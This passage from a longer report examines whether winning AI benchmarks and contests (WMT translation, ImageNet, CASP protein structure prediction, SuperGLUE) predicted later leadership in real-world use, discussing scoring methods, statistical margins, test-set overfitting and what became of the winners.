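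A metric can also miss an error that any reader would notice. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, generated translations for the 2026 contest with seven models under various prompts, then chose among them by combining the rankings of two neural metrics. Language-identification software flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents as being in the wrong language. Nine of those were false alarms, where it mislabelled Indonesian as Malay. But 51 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh were in fluent Russian, and most of the mistakes in the whole set were also fluent text in the wrong language.

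Kanojia and colleagues subtracted points from the wrong-language documents to remove them, and entered the result in the contest. Human annotators then exposed a bigger problem, which was that the metric had chosen much worse translations for some documents when better ones were available. The entry scored within about two ESA points of the six strongest participating systems where the procedure had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 14 to 17 points behind them where it had kept one from an open translation model. The documents with open-model translations weren't harder, since Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 82.5 on them and 82.8 on the others.

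### The 2026 results

For 2026, WMT's organisers dropped the preliminary automatic ranking and promised human judging for every system, apart from obviously broken ones. They planned to concentrate the annotators' effort where it was most useful. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) explain how this can work in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. In one version, the chance that annotators next see a system's output is inversely proportional to its current rank, so the leader gets about four times as many judgments as the system in fourth place. This is a good way to find the best system, but a buyer will learn less from it about whether the twentieth system is better than the twenty-fifth.

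Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the results from the human judgments that WMT released. Their analysis covers 44 systems in 16 of the 23 language pairs, with scores from 383 annotators. Human translation from scratch came first. The six strongest participating systems were Gemini 3.1 Pro, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen, GPT-5.5 and UvA-MT.

Kanojia and colleagues also compared their own entry with each of the six systems on the same passages. Their combined figures put Gemini ahead of that entry by about 6.8 ESA points, TRIVE and Wayfinder by 6.7, Lumen by 6.6, UvA-MT by 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by 4.3. Annotators saw a different selection of passages for each system, so the order of the first four is weak evidence of which is better.

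The ranking depends on how the scores are averaged. Translations that people produced by correcting machine output come eighth if every passage counts equally, but second if every document does. Counting documents equally gives much more weight to speech, because a spoken document was always a single passage, while a software document could have up to 37. A company that translates software menus should probably care more about the average over passages, and one that subtitles videos about the average over documents.

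Some of the leading entries were also built on other organisations' models. UvA-MT is from the University of Amsterdam, but its translations came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. Each model translated a document eight times, with each attempt meant to improve on the last. Gemini then compared the candidates in pairs, making 142 comparisons per document. It's debatable whether a win for such a system should be credited to the university or to Google and OpenAI. The procedure would also be expensive for a free service that translates a lot of text.

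Lumen is a more practical product. It has only 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and Alibaba has released it openly. Before the human results, Wang and colleagues used a language model as the judge and estimated that Lumen was about as good as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human scores supported that estimate. An organisation that wanted to translate confidential documents on its own computers would have learned something useful from the contest, even if few people ever heard of Lumen.

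Automatic and human rankings still disagreed in 2026. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the systems by an automatic count of their errors. Across language pairs, machine translations corrected by people had an average rank of 1.3 and human translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, but human judges put the translations from scratch first. The automatic method may have favored the polish that comes from correcting a draft.

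Automatic scores can still get the broad order right. Kanojia and colleagues scored 38 systems by how many character sequences their output shared with the machine-made references. The resulting order agreed with the human ranking on about four in five pairs of systems. But GPT-5.5 ranked first on this measure and eighth with the human judges. It had written 23% of the references, so it was partly being scored on its resemblance to its own work.

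### Errors in real documents

None of these rankings measures how often a translation is good enough to use. *Hy-MT3* (2026) offers some evidence. Before building its newest model, Tencent checked 5,000 samples from real-world use and found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of the translations by its earlier model, Hy-MT2-30B-A3B. In 21.2%, the model left something out or added something that wasn't in the original. Hy-MT2-30B-A3B is a 2026 model, not the system that topped the automatic ranking the year before.

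The same model had scored very well on a standard benchmark, with 92 out of 100 on Tencent's own measure when translating between English and 31 languages other than Chinese. The audit used a different set of texts and counted any accuracy problem, however small, so the two figures don't contradict each other. A translation can have a good average score and still contain a mistake that someone needs to fix.

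Tencent had a reason to assess the old model harshly, since it was introducing a replacement that it says cuts the share of translations containing mistranslations by 43%. An automatic judge also appears to have labelled the errors. In a separate test, that judge agreed with experts on about 60% of comparisons between translations, slightly more often than the average professional annotator did. The 56% figure is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be far too high for such errors to be rare.

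Cohere's human evaluation supports the same conclusion. Annotators checked one strong system's translations and found at least one major error in 15.8% of passages from the 2024 contest and 24.0% of those from 2026. The 2026 test was deliberately harder, so the increase doesn't mean the system had got worse. But almost a quarter of the 2026 passages had a major error even in widely spoken languages such as German, Spanish and Japanese. Someone who can't read the original would have trouble spotting many of these errors, especially when a fluent translation leaves out a sentence.

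## Image recognition: what became of the ImageNet winners

Eight different teams won the main track of the ImageNet challenge, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017. The winners included Google, Microsoft, a start-up and a Chinese police research institute. The most influential winner was a group of three from the University of Toronto. Almost everyone in computer vision adopted their method, and Google hired all three.

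### Five guesses per photograph

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million photographs in 21,841 categories. A team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li downloaded the pictures from the web and paid about 50,000 people to label and check them. *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022) recounts that before ImageNet, the most popular dataset for recognising objects covered only 20 kinds.

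The challenge used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then ran them on test photographs whose labels the organisers kept hidden. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the goal as finding photographs and annotating them automatically. Image search engines and photo libraries do much the same, so a win could plausibly have helped predict who would lead in those products.

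The main measure was the top-five error:

top-five error = (photographs whose correct label is missing from the system's five guesses) / (all test photographs)

Each photograph had one official label, even if it showed several things. If the label for a picture of a dog on a sofa was "sofa", a system could guess "dog" first and still be right, as long as "sofa" was among its other four guesses.

Accepting a correct label anywhere in five guesses is fairer than marking only the first guess, but it is generous. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports that one of the best networks of 2018 had the right label among its five guesses 96% of the time, while its first guess was right 83% of the time. An app that files each photo under a single heading depends on the first guess.

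The winners from 2015 onwards also beat the human error rate, which Li and Deng put at 5.1% in *Where have we been?*. That figure comes from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who took the test himself. People tended to confuse similar categories or forget that a category existed, and ImageNet has more than a hundred categories for dogs alone. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the systems could see better than people.

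### Eight years, eight winners

Russakovsky and colleagues give the results up to 2014, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives those for later years. All error rates below are for systems that used only the organisers' training pictures.

| Year | Winning team | Organisation | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | NEC Labs America, with the University of Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% |
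| 2011 | XRCE | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Clarifai, a start-up | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | MSRA | Microsoft Research Asia | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | A research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security | 3.0% |
| 2017 | WMW | Momenta, a Chinese start-up, with the University of Oxford | 2.3% |

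Some of these wins were much more decisive than others. In 2012, SuperVision finished almost ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. In 2016, ImageNet's official results listed error rates of 2.991% for Trimps-Soushen and 3.031% for a team called ResNeXt. The test set contained 100,000 photographs, as Weilin notes in *LSVRC Winners 2010*, so the margin was 40 photographs. Unless the two systems made nearly identical mistakes, a gap that small could easily have been luck.

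A team's early results could also be a poor guide to its later ones. The same police institute entered in 2013 and had an error rate of 26.2%, worse than all but one of the 18 teams in the classification track, but it won three years later.

### Where the winners went

Members of the 2010 team later took senior jobs at Baidu, Google and Huawei. One of them, Kai Yu, set up Baidu's deep learning institute and then founded Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for driver assistance. NEC sells face recognition systems, but it was in that business before the contest began. Xerox, whose researchers won in 2011, sold its European research centre to the South Korean internet company Naver in 2017.

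The three members of SuperVision, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, set up a company called DNNresearch, which Google bought in March 2013. The company had no products, so Google was paying for the people and their ideas. Within months Google was using a network of the same kind to find objects in users' photos, even photos without captions. Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI.

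Clarifai, the next winner, tried to build an independent business. Its founder, Matthew Zeiler, had just completed a doctorate at New York University (NYU), and by 2017 the company had raised about $40 million. NYU lists it as active, with customers in business and government, and describes it as a market leader since it took the top five places in 2013. Those five places must have gone to versions of Clarifai's own system, because the organisers' table of teams ranks another team second. An analyst firm named Clarifai a leader in computer vision platforms in 2019. Its technical lead had been brief, however, as at least eight teams in the 2014 contest had lower error rates than Clarifai's winning entry in 2013.

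Google won in 2014, and the two Oxford researchers who came second in classification soon joined its DeepMind lab. Google launched Google Photos in 2015, which passed a billion users in 2019.

The Microsoft group that won in 2015 dispersed quickly. Kaiming He moved to Facebook and was on the ResNeXt team that lost the 2016 contest by 40 photographs. Jian Sun became chief scientist at Megvii, a Chinese company known for face recognition, and Shaoqing Ren helped to found Momenta. The institute behind Trimps-Soushen, the team that won in 2016, works for the police and doesn't compete in a consumer market, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how widely its systems are used.

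Momenta is the best example among the winners of a start-up that won and then led. It became one of the main suppliers of driver-assistance software in China, and SAIC, Toyota, Bosch and General Motors invested in it in 2021. Its success probably owed little to its 2017 win. Systems in the contest had to name the object in a photograph, whereas driving software has to locate everything around the car, predict what will move and decide what to do. The win may have helped Momenta recruit engineers and attract investors, but that is a much weaker link to its later success than winning a test of driving would have been.

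### The side tracks

ImageNet also had contests for locating objects, detecting every object in a picture, classifying scenes and detecting objects in video. Hikvision won the scene classification track in 2016 and came second in locating and detecting objects. It leads the world in surveillance cameras, but it was already the largest maker before it won anything at ImageNet. That lead gave the company the money and engineers to do well in a contest.

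Hikvision lost the detection contest to CUImage, a team from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The organisers decided the winner by counting the categories in which each entry did best. CUImage led in 109 of the 200 categories and Hikvision's best entry in 30, although their average precision was nearly equal, at 66.3% and 65.3%. The university's computer vision laboratory had already produced SenseTime, which became one of China's largest sellers of image recognition software. The University of Amsterdam won side tracks in 2011 and 2013, and the chip company Qualcomm bought its spin-off Euvision in 2014.

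ImageNet's official results for 2017 show different teams winning in classification, localisation, detection and video. Under the rule that counts every winner, image recognition falls under the first outcome, because Google won in 2014 and has the most widely used image search engine and a huge photo service. This verdict is generous, because Google's image search was already dominant before 2010 and anyone could have predicted its position without the contest. The 2012 result was more informative and fits the second outcome, in which the winner's people or method led elsewhere.

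### Methods that everyone could use

The SuperVision team entered a convolutional neural network, which learns small visual patterns such as edges and combines them into larger ones over many layers. Earlier winners had relied on features that researchers designed by hand. The team trained the network's 60 million adjustable numbers on graphics processors and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

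Most teams had switched to convolutional networks by 2013, and nearly all had by 2014. ResNet, Microsoft's winning design from 2015, spread just as fast. It adds shortcuts that carry information past some of the layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train. In 2016, at least nine of the 21 teams in the main detection track named ResNet in the short descriptions of their entries. Microsoft had published the design, so its rivals could build on it immediately.

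The methods also reached products. Li and Krishna write that image search engines, and phones that group photos by face, use the kinds of algorithms that researchers first developed for the challenge. By their account, almost every method in computer vision now starts from a model trained on ImageNet. Li led the project and may take a favourable view of its influence, but she and Krishna also describe medical imaging as an important exception. Researchers in that field have had to work differently because ImageNet has no pictures of tumours, and the experts who can label medical images are scarce and expensive.

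### Baidu's extra submissions

Researchers could also test systems on the organisers' server between the annual contests, but each team could submit only twice a week. In June 2015 the organisers announced that a group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit would have allowed about 48 submissions. The organisers told the group not to submit again for 12 months, which ruled it out of the 2015 contest, and Baidu apologised. Baidu had earlier announced an error rate of 4.58%, lower than Google's 4.82%.

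The limit was meant to prevent overfitting to the test set. Every score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so a team that keeps the changes that raise its score gradually fits its system to the test photographs.

Even a team that learned nothing from its scores would gain from having more attempts. For a system with a true error rate p on a test of n photographs, the standard error of the measured rate is

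√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 4.6% and n = 100,000, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points. If a team submitted 200 equally good systems whose scores varied independently, the best would on average look about 0.18 points better than it was. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points. Versions of the same system make many of the same mistakes, so the gain from picking the luckiest one would be smaller, but a team that used each score to decide what to try next could gain more.

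### New photographs, nearly the same order

Even researchers who followed the rules had been tuning their systems to the same pictures for years. To measure the harm, Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They chose pictures uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals, and gave the people checking the labels the original instructions. They modelled the new set on the one whose labels are public, which most papers report results on, so their findings don't directly concern the hidden test.

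As mentioned earlier, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the order of the models barely changed. For first guesses, a straight line described the relationship well:

accuracy on new photographs = 1.11 × accuracy on old photographs − 20.2

A model with 70% accuracy on the old photographs would therefore be expected to get 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% would be expected to get 68.6%, a slightly smaller drop. If overfitting were the main cause of the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers could learn from years of earlier results on the old photographs.

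Recht and colleagues think it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures they had collected, the models' accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. A small difference in how people filtered the photographs was apparently enough to cause the whole drop.

The order was less stable at the top. The model that ranked first on the old photographs came third on the new ones, and the model that had ranked fourth came first, though both got 72.2% of the new photographs right. AlexNet stayed in 64th place. The study therefore supports using the ranking to tell a good model from a poor one, but not to choose between the best few.

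### Different pictures

Recht and colleagues had tried to copy ImageNet as closely as they could. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 pictures in each, but chose categories unrelated to ImageNet's. A language model matched web pictures to categories by their captions, and nobody checked the labels by hand, so some were wrong.

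Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on ImageNot, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy was about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order and the size of each improvement over earlier designs was roughly the same. Researchers would probably have arrived at similar designs if they had spent the decade competing on a different large collection of web pictures.

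There are two reasons for caution. The nine designs range from AlexNet to far more accurate modern networks, so ranking them is easier than ranking the top entrants from a single year. Salaudeen and Hardt also chose designs that had become popular, which researchers may have kept using partly because they worked on other data.

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether the ranking matters in practical work. They took 19 models trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six practical tasks, using data that experts had assembled for specific uses rather than collected from the web. The table shows the average rise in each task's score for every 10 points of extra ImageNet accuracy, among models already above 70% on ImageNet. All task scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

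| Task | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.0 |

The satellite result is easy to explain, because most of the models were already more than 99% accurate and had little room to improve. The models had more room on the eye disease task, where the winner of the original contest had scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. Fang and colleagues raised their scores on that task by at least 0.03 by using more varied training pictures, higher resolution and extra data. After those changes, a 50-layer ResNet scored 0.896 and a 152-layer one 0.890, although the deeper network is better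 on ImageNet.

These findings are compatible with ImageNot's. ImageNot used pictures from the web, as ImageNet did, while Fang and colleagues used pictures from microscopes, satellites and clinics. When they ran their procedure on a standard dataset of web pictures, better ImageNet models did better on it too, so the difference in results is more likely due to the pictures than to the method. When weaker models were included, scores on the practical tasks generally rose with ImageNet accuracy, but improvements beyond about 70% accuracy often made little difference.

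In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt used captions to select new web pictures for ImageNet's categories and found that models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them. They argue that ImageNet's photographs are unusually simple and typical examples of their categories. A company whose customers take blurry photos of cluttered rooms can't expect a winning model to match its competition accuracy, even if that model is still the best one available.

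### Ranking networks and ranking companies

The studies by Recht, by Fang and by Salaudeen and their colleagues rank models or network designs, not companies. If ResNet beats older designs on nearly everyone's photographs, Microsoft's competitors have good reason to use it too, so Microsoft gains no lasting advantage over them from having invented it. A stable ranking of published designs may even make it harder for the inventor to stay ahead, because rivals can copy the best design, confident that it will work for them.

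Two things limited how well an ImageNet ranking could predict leadership in real-world use. Winners generally didn't keep their methods secret, and the organisers invited successful teams to explain them at a workshop. Accuracy on similar pictures also generally wasn't the main thing customers wanted. They wanted things the contest didn't measure too, such as somewhere to store their photos or a camera that worked at night.

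Data can also matter more than the choice of network. The winning team in the eye disease contest trained on 88,702 additional photographs from an earlier contest. Other entrants could use those photographs too, but a hospital group or camera maker can collect pictures that its rivals will never see.

For a buyer with a practical task, a model's scores on other practical tasks are a better guide than its ImageNet score. Fang and colleagues found that a model's average score on five of their tasks helped predict its score on the sixth, even after they accounted for its ImageNet accuracy. This held for every task except classifying satellite images, where almost all the models were nearly perfect.

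## Protein structure prediction: a win that did predict leadership

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. Its task is much closer to the work people want done than ImageNet's was. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind first entered in 2018. Its 2020 entry, AlphaFold2, won by a huge margin and became the standard tool in the field. This case also fits the first outcome, in which the winning organisation led. It is more informative than Google's wins in translation and image recognition because DeepMind had no existing lead in biology that would have made the result easy to guess.

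### How CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence is fairly easy, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take years. In CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, entrants predict shapes from sequences.

CASP's organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or will soon solve, but haven't published. Research groups typically have three weeks to submit predictions, while automatic servers have 72 hours (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. Nobody can train on the answers, because they aren't public and in some cases don't exist yet. Scientists were also already studying these proteins for their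 own reasons.

The competition's targets don't perfectly match everyday research. The organisers choose demanding proteins, which are harder to predict on average than a random newly solved structure, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Some targets are complexes of several protein chains, and until 2024 the organisers told entrants how many copies of each chain a complex contained, which a researcher may not know.

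The main score is the Global Distance Test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines the usual version as an average of four percentages:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of its position in the laboratory structure. The other three percentages use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is their average, about 84. A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory structure, since laboratory structures also contain errors.

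### AlphaFold's two entries

In 2018 AlphaFold came first on proteins unlike any with a known structure, though another group won on proteins with known relatives. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) puts AlphaFold's lead on the hardest proteins at around six GDT points.

That lead lasted for one round. By 2020 more than half of the entries used some form of deep learning, and other groups had systems that outperformed DeepMind's 2018 system.

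DeepMind built a new system for CASP14. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, report a median GDT of 92.4. The system scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 domains, the compact sections of protein that the assessors scored separately. DeepMind (2020) reports a median of 87.0 on the hardest class of proteins. The system's lead over the next team on those proteins had grown to 25 points. Other groups scored higher than DeepMind on only four targets.

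CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction is above the average entry. In CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment*, AlphaFold2 scored a total of 244.0, or 2.65 per domain. David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second with 90.8, or 0.99 per domain. That gap is too large to have come from luck in the choice of proteins.

The assessors, who saw the results before they knew which group had submitted them, were suspicious at first. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". A laboratory then entered a protein from its own research as an extra target. AlphaFold2's prediction scored about 80, and the next best scored about 55.

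In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi calls the 2012 ImageNet result incremental compared with AlphaFold2. He likens AlphaFold2 to a system that reached 2020's ImageNet accuracy in 2012.

### From contest entry to standard tool

A winning entry can be too slow or awkward for anyone else to use, as Cambridge's Broadcast News system was. AlphaFold2 produced its predictions within a day, and usually much faster, but DeepMind's researchers checked each one and intervened in a few.

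One target was an RNA polymerase with 2,180 amino acids, which was longer than the network could handle well. The system's separate prediction of one section scored 16.6. The researchers raised that to 83.3 by giving the system better data on related proteins and using predictions of the separate parts as a guide to the whole. After they trained the network further on longer stretches of protein, it scored 82.3 on the same section without their help. Removing the need for manual help made large-scale use possible, since nobody could have corrected millions of predictions by hand.

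DeepMind published the method and released the code in July 2021 (Synced, 2021). It also released a free database of predictions, so biologists could look up a structure without running any software. According to Moran (2026), the database covers some 200 million proteins, nearly every one known to science. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work (*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*).

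Most of AlphaFold's competitors started using it, which is better evidence that people rely on it than a prize or a large database.

### The later winners

DeepMind did not enter the next two rounds, but AlphaFold was everywhere in them.

| Year | Leading entrants on single proteins | AlphaFold's part in the round |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AlphaFold, on the hardest proteins | DeepMind entered it |
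| 2020 | AlphaFold2 | DeepMind entered it |
| 2022 | PEZYFoldings, UM-TBM and Yang-Server | Other groups ran it for comparison, and most of the leaders used it |
| 2024 | Three entries from the Yang laboratory | An academic entered AlphaFold3, and most methods used some version |
| 2026 | Nankai University with a supercomputing centre in Tianjin | The organisers arranged for entrants to receive AlphaFold-based models of complexes |

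Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, found that no group stood out in 2022. Plain AlphaFold2 finished a little behind the leaders. The best method that did not use AlphaFold2 came from Baker's group, the runner-up in 2020, and ranked 28th of the 118 groups assessed.

Many of the leaders had improved AlphaFold's inputs. The system compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. Several leading groups searched more databases for related sequences, tried different sets of those sequences and kept the most promising prediction.

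The same approach won in 2024. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that the top three groups all came from the Yang laboratory and used AlphaFold3, which DeepMind had released that year. Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University entered AlphaFold3 through its public server. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) reports that AlphaFold3 had an average GDT of 87.1, compared with about 85.5 for AlphaFold2, and that there were only small differences between AlphaFold3 and the top-ranked groups.

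Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, conclude that no group had "really left the AlphaFolds in the dust". On single proteins, there was little room to do so, because predictions were already about as close to the laboratory structures as errors in those structures allowed. A GDT ranking therefore mostly measured which groups avoided the occasional bad failure.

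These winners therefore didn't displace AlphaFold, and their success probably encouraged more people to use it. A forecaster who expected every CASP winner to become the market leader would have been right about 2020 but, so far, wrong about 2022 and 2024.

For 2026, CASP's organisers concentrated on problems that deep learning had not solved. 269 groups registered, and the results came out around the opening of the conference in Rome on November 30. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the team from Nankai University and Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, protein complexes overall and immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects from their output. The report relies on a supercomputing centre that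 was part of the winning team, and does not give the margins of victory. It is too early to say whether many biologists will use the system.

### Why this win predicted leadership

Three things probably helped: the margin was large, the contest resembled the real task, and DeepMind had the means to distribute its system and wanted to. We can't tell from one success how much each contributed, but other contests give some clues.

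Neither a large winning margin nor a close match between the contest and the real-world task is enough to make a winner the leader in real-world use. The Toronto team won ImageNet easily in 2012 but had no product. The CASP winners of 2022 and 2024 faced much the same task as AlphaFold2 had, but did not go on to lead.

The 2022 results for protein complexes count against the idea that a large margin decides who leads. *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server* reports that the winner had a total z-score of 35.4, while a plain version of AlphaFold built for complexes had 12.3 and came 31st. That lead was proportionally slightly larger than AlphaFold2's over Baker's group in 2020. But AlphaFold2 beat systems that worked differently, whereas the best methods for complexes in 2022 were mostly built around AlphaFold. A laboratory that wanted better predictions could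 often get them by running AlphaFold many more times with varied settings, without switching to a rival.

Free distribution removed some of the obstacles that had kept contest winners from leading the market elsewhere. Dictation customers could save money by choosing a slightly less accurate program, but biologists gained nothing by choosing a less accurate structure when the best one was free and already in a database. DeepMind also didn't need a sales force, and its users mostly wanted the accuracy that the contest measured.

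AlphaFold3 was less freely available at first. During the 2024 contest, people could use it only through a web server, which accepted a short list of small molecules and no more than 5,000 amino acids or other building blocks at a time. When a target included a molecule that wasn't on the list, Elofsson had to run the prediction with the most similar listed molecule and then substitute the right one. A company designing a new drug would have had the same problem. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* notes that the competing models Boltz and Chai soon followed.

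AlphaFold's database also has a rival. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas, made with a tool called ESMFold2, that covers far more proteins. An earlier ESM method ranked only 74th at CASP in 2022, which gave little indication that a later one would produce such a large atlas. But the atlas's wider coverage doesn't mean it has more users, and it appeared after the five-year period for judging the 2020 win had ended.

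### What accurate structures leave out

AlphaFold leads the field, but it doesn't work on every protein. Many proteins change shape as they work, and a single prediction captures only one of the shapes. One of the 2020 targets was a transporter that can open towards either the inside or outside of a cell. AlphaFold2's first five predictions were nearly identical, and DeepMind's researchers had to withhold most of the data on related proteins to get the other shape. In 2024 the assessors counted partial successes on five of ten targets with several distinct shapes, but only one of the five involved an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape.

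Immune complexes are also difficult because an antibody and the molecule it binds don't share the long evolutionary history that helps AlphaFold predict which amino acids touch. The most successful group in 2024 combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method and still did poorly on three of the eight targets.

Deep learning predicted RNA structures no better than traditional methods did, and both usually failed unless a similar structure was already known. When Elofsson used AlphaFold3 to predict structures with several RNA chains, 309 of 420 predictions had chains occupying the same space.

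Large proteins are also harder to predict. For 21 of the 54 single-protein targets in 2024, no group reached a GDT of 90, and 18 of those 21 had at least 500 amino acids. Researchers had suspected that proteins embedded in cell membranes were harder to predict too, but scores from the last three rounds show no difference. Those rounds included only 15 such targets, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

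Drug designers need to know where a small molecule will sit on a protein and how strongly it will bind. In 2024 two drug companies supplied CASP with structures from their own research. AlphaFold3 beat every entrant at placing the molecules, with a median error of just over 1 ångström. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think chemists would want an error below 1 ångström, a standard that only about half of the predictions met. The test was also fairly easy, because laboratories had already published structures containing fragments of many of the molecules.

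In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, announced a system with more than twice AlphaFold3's accuracy on a harder test of this kind. The company presents it as a way to connect structure prediction to drug discovery.

Predictions of binding strength were much worse. In 2024, the best match between predicted and measured rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ignoring ties, that means about 71% of pairs of molecules were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions did not improve when the organisers gave entrants the laboratory structures and let them try again.

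## Language model leaderboards: SuperGLUE, Chatbot Arena and actual use

Language models are harder to rank than the protein predictions in CASP, which assessors can compare with structures determined in a laboratory. A request for a cover letter, for example, has no single correct answer. Some organisers have therefore asked only questions with fixed answers, as in the SuperGLUE benchmark. Others let people vote for the reply they prefer, as on the website Chatbot Arena.

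OpenAI went on to lead in real-world use with ChatGPT, although its GPT-3 model had scored far below the leading companies' models on SuperGLUE. SuperGLUE therefore fits the third outcome, in which an entrant other than the winner led in use. Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, when ChatGPT was already the best-known chatbot, so its early rankings couldn't have predicted ChatGPT's success.

### Nine tests, then eight harder ones

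GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combined nine existing tests of English into a single score. Developers could download training examples, but the organisers kept the test answers private. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best system scored 88.4 a little over a year after GLUE's launch, compared with an estimated 87.1 for non-experts. But models remained far behind people on a separate set of difficult sentence pairs, scoring 0.42 to their 0.80.

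Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE to replace GLUE. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and chose the rest from about 30 proposals, dropping any that were too easy for existing models. One of the eight tasks asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, and another asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In a third, the system picks the likelier cause of an event, such as whether someone's body cast a shadow over the grass because the sun was rising or because somebody had cut the grass.

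A system's overall score was the average of its scores on the eight tasks, weighted equally. Like ImageNet's organisers, Wang and colleagues limited submissions, allowing each user two a day and six a month.

Equal weighting gave the smallest tests a lot of influence. The test that asks what a pronoun refers to had only 146 questions, so each one was worth about 0.09 points of the final score (100/146/8). The table shows the scores developers reported for some of the best-known systems.

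| System | Organisation | Year | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with extra training | The benchmark's organisers | 2019 | 71.5 |
| T5 | Google | 2019 | 88.9 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 71.8 |
| DeBERTa | Microsoft | 2021 | 90.3 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | Baidu | 2021 | 90.6 |
| Vega v2 | JD, a Chinese online retailer | 2022 | 91.3 |
| People (estimate) | – | 2019 | 89.8 |

ERNIE led DeBERTa by 0.3 points, a gap DeBERTa could have closed by answering four more pronoun questions correctly. GPT-3 was much too far behind the leaders for a few questions to explain the difference.

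ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the month after JD reported Vega's score, and quickly became the most widely used chatbot. Microsoft, whose DeBERTa had once led the SuperGLUE leaderboard, built a search chatbot on OpenAI's technology in early 2023.

OpenAI had done better on GLUE, the earlier benchmark. Its first GPT model led in 2018 with a score of 72.8, compared with 66.5 for the previous kind of system, until Google's BERT reached 80.2. That brief lead might have kept OpenAI on a forecaster's shortlist, but the SuperGLUE rankings before ChatGPT's launch gave little reason to put it first.

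### What fine-tuning to the test rewarded

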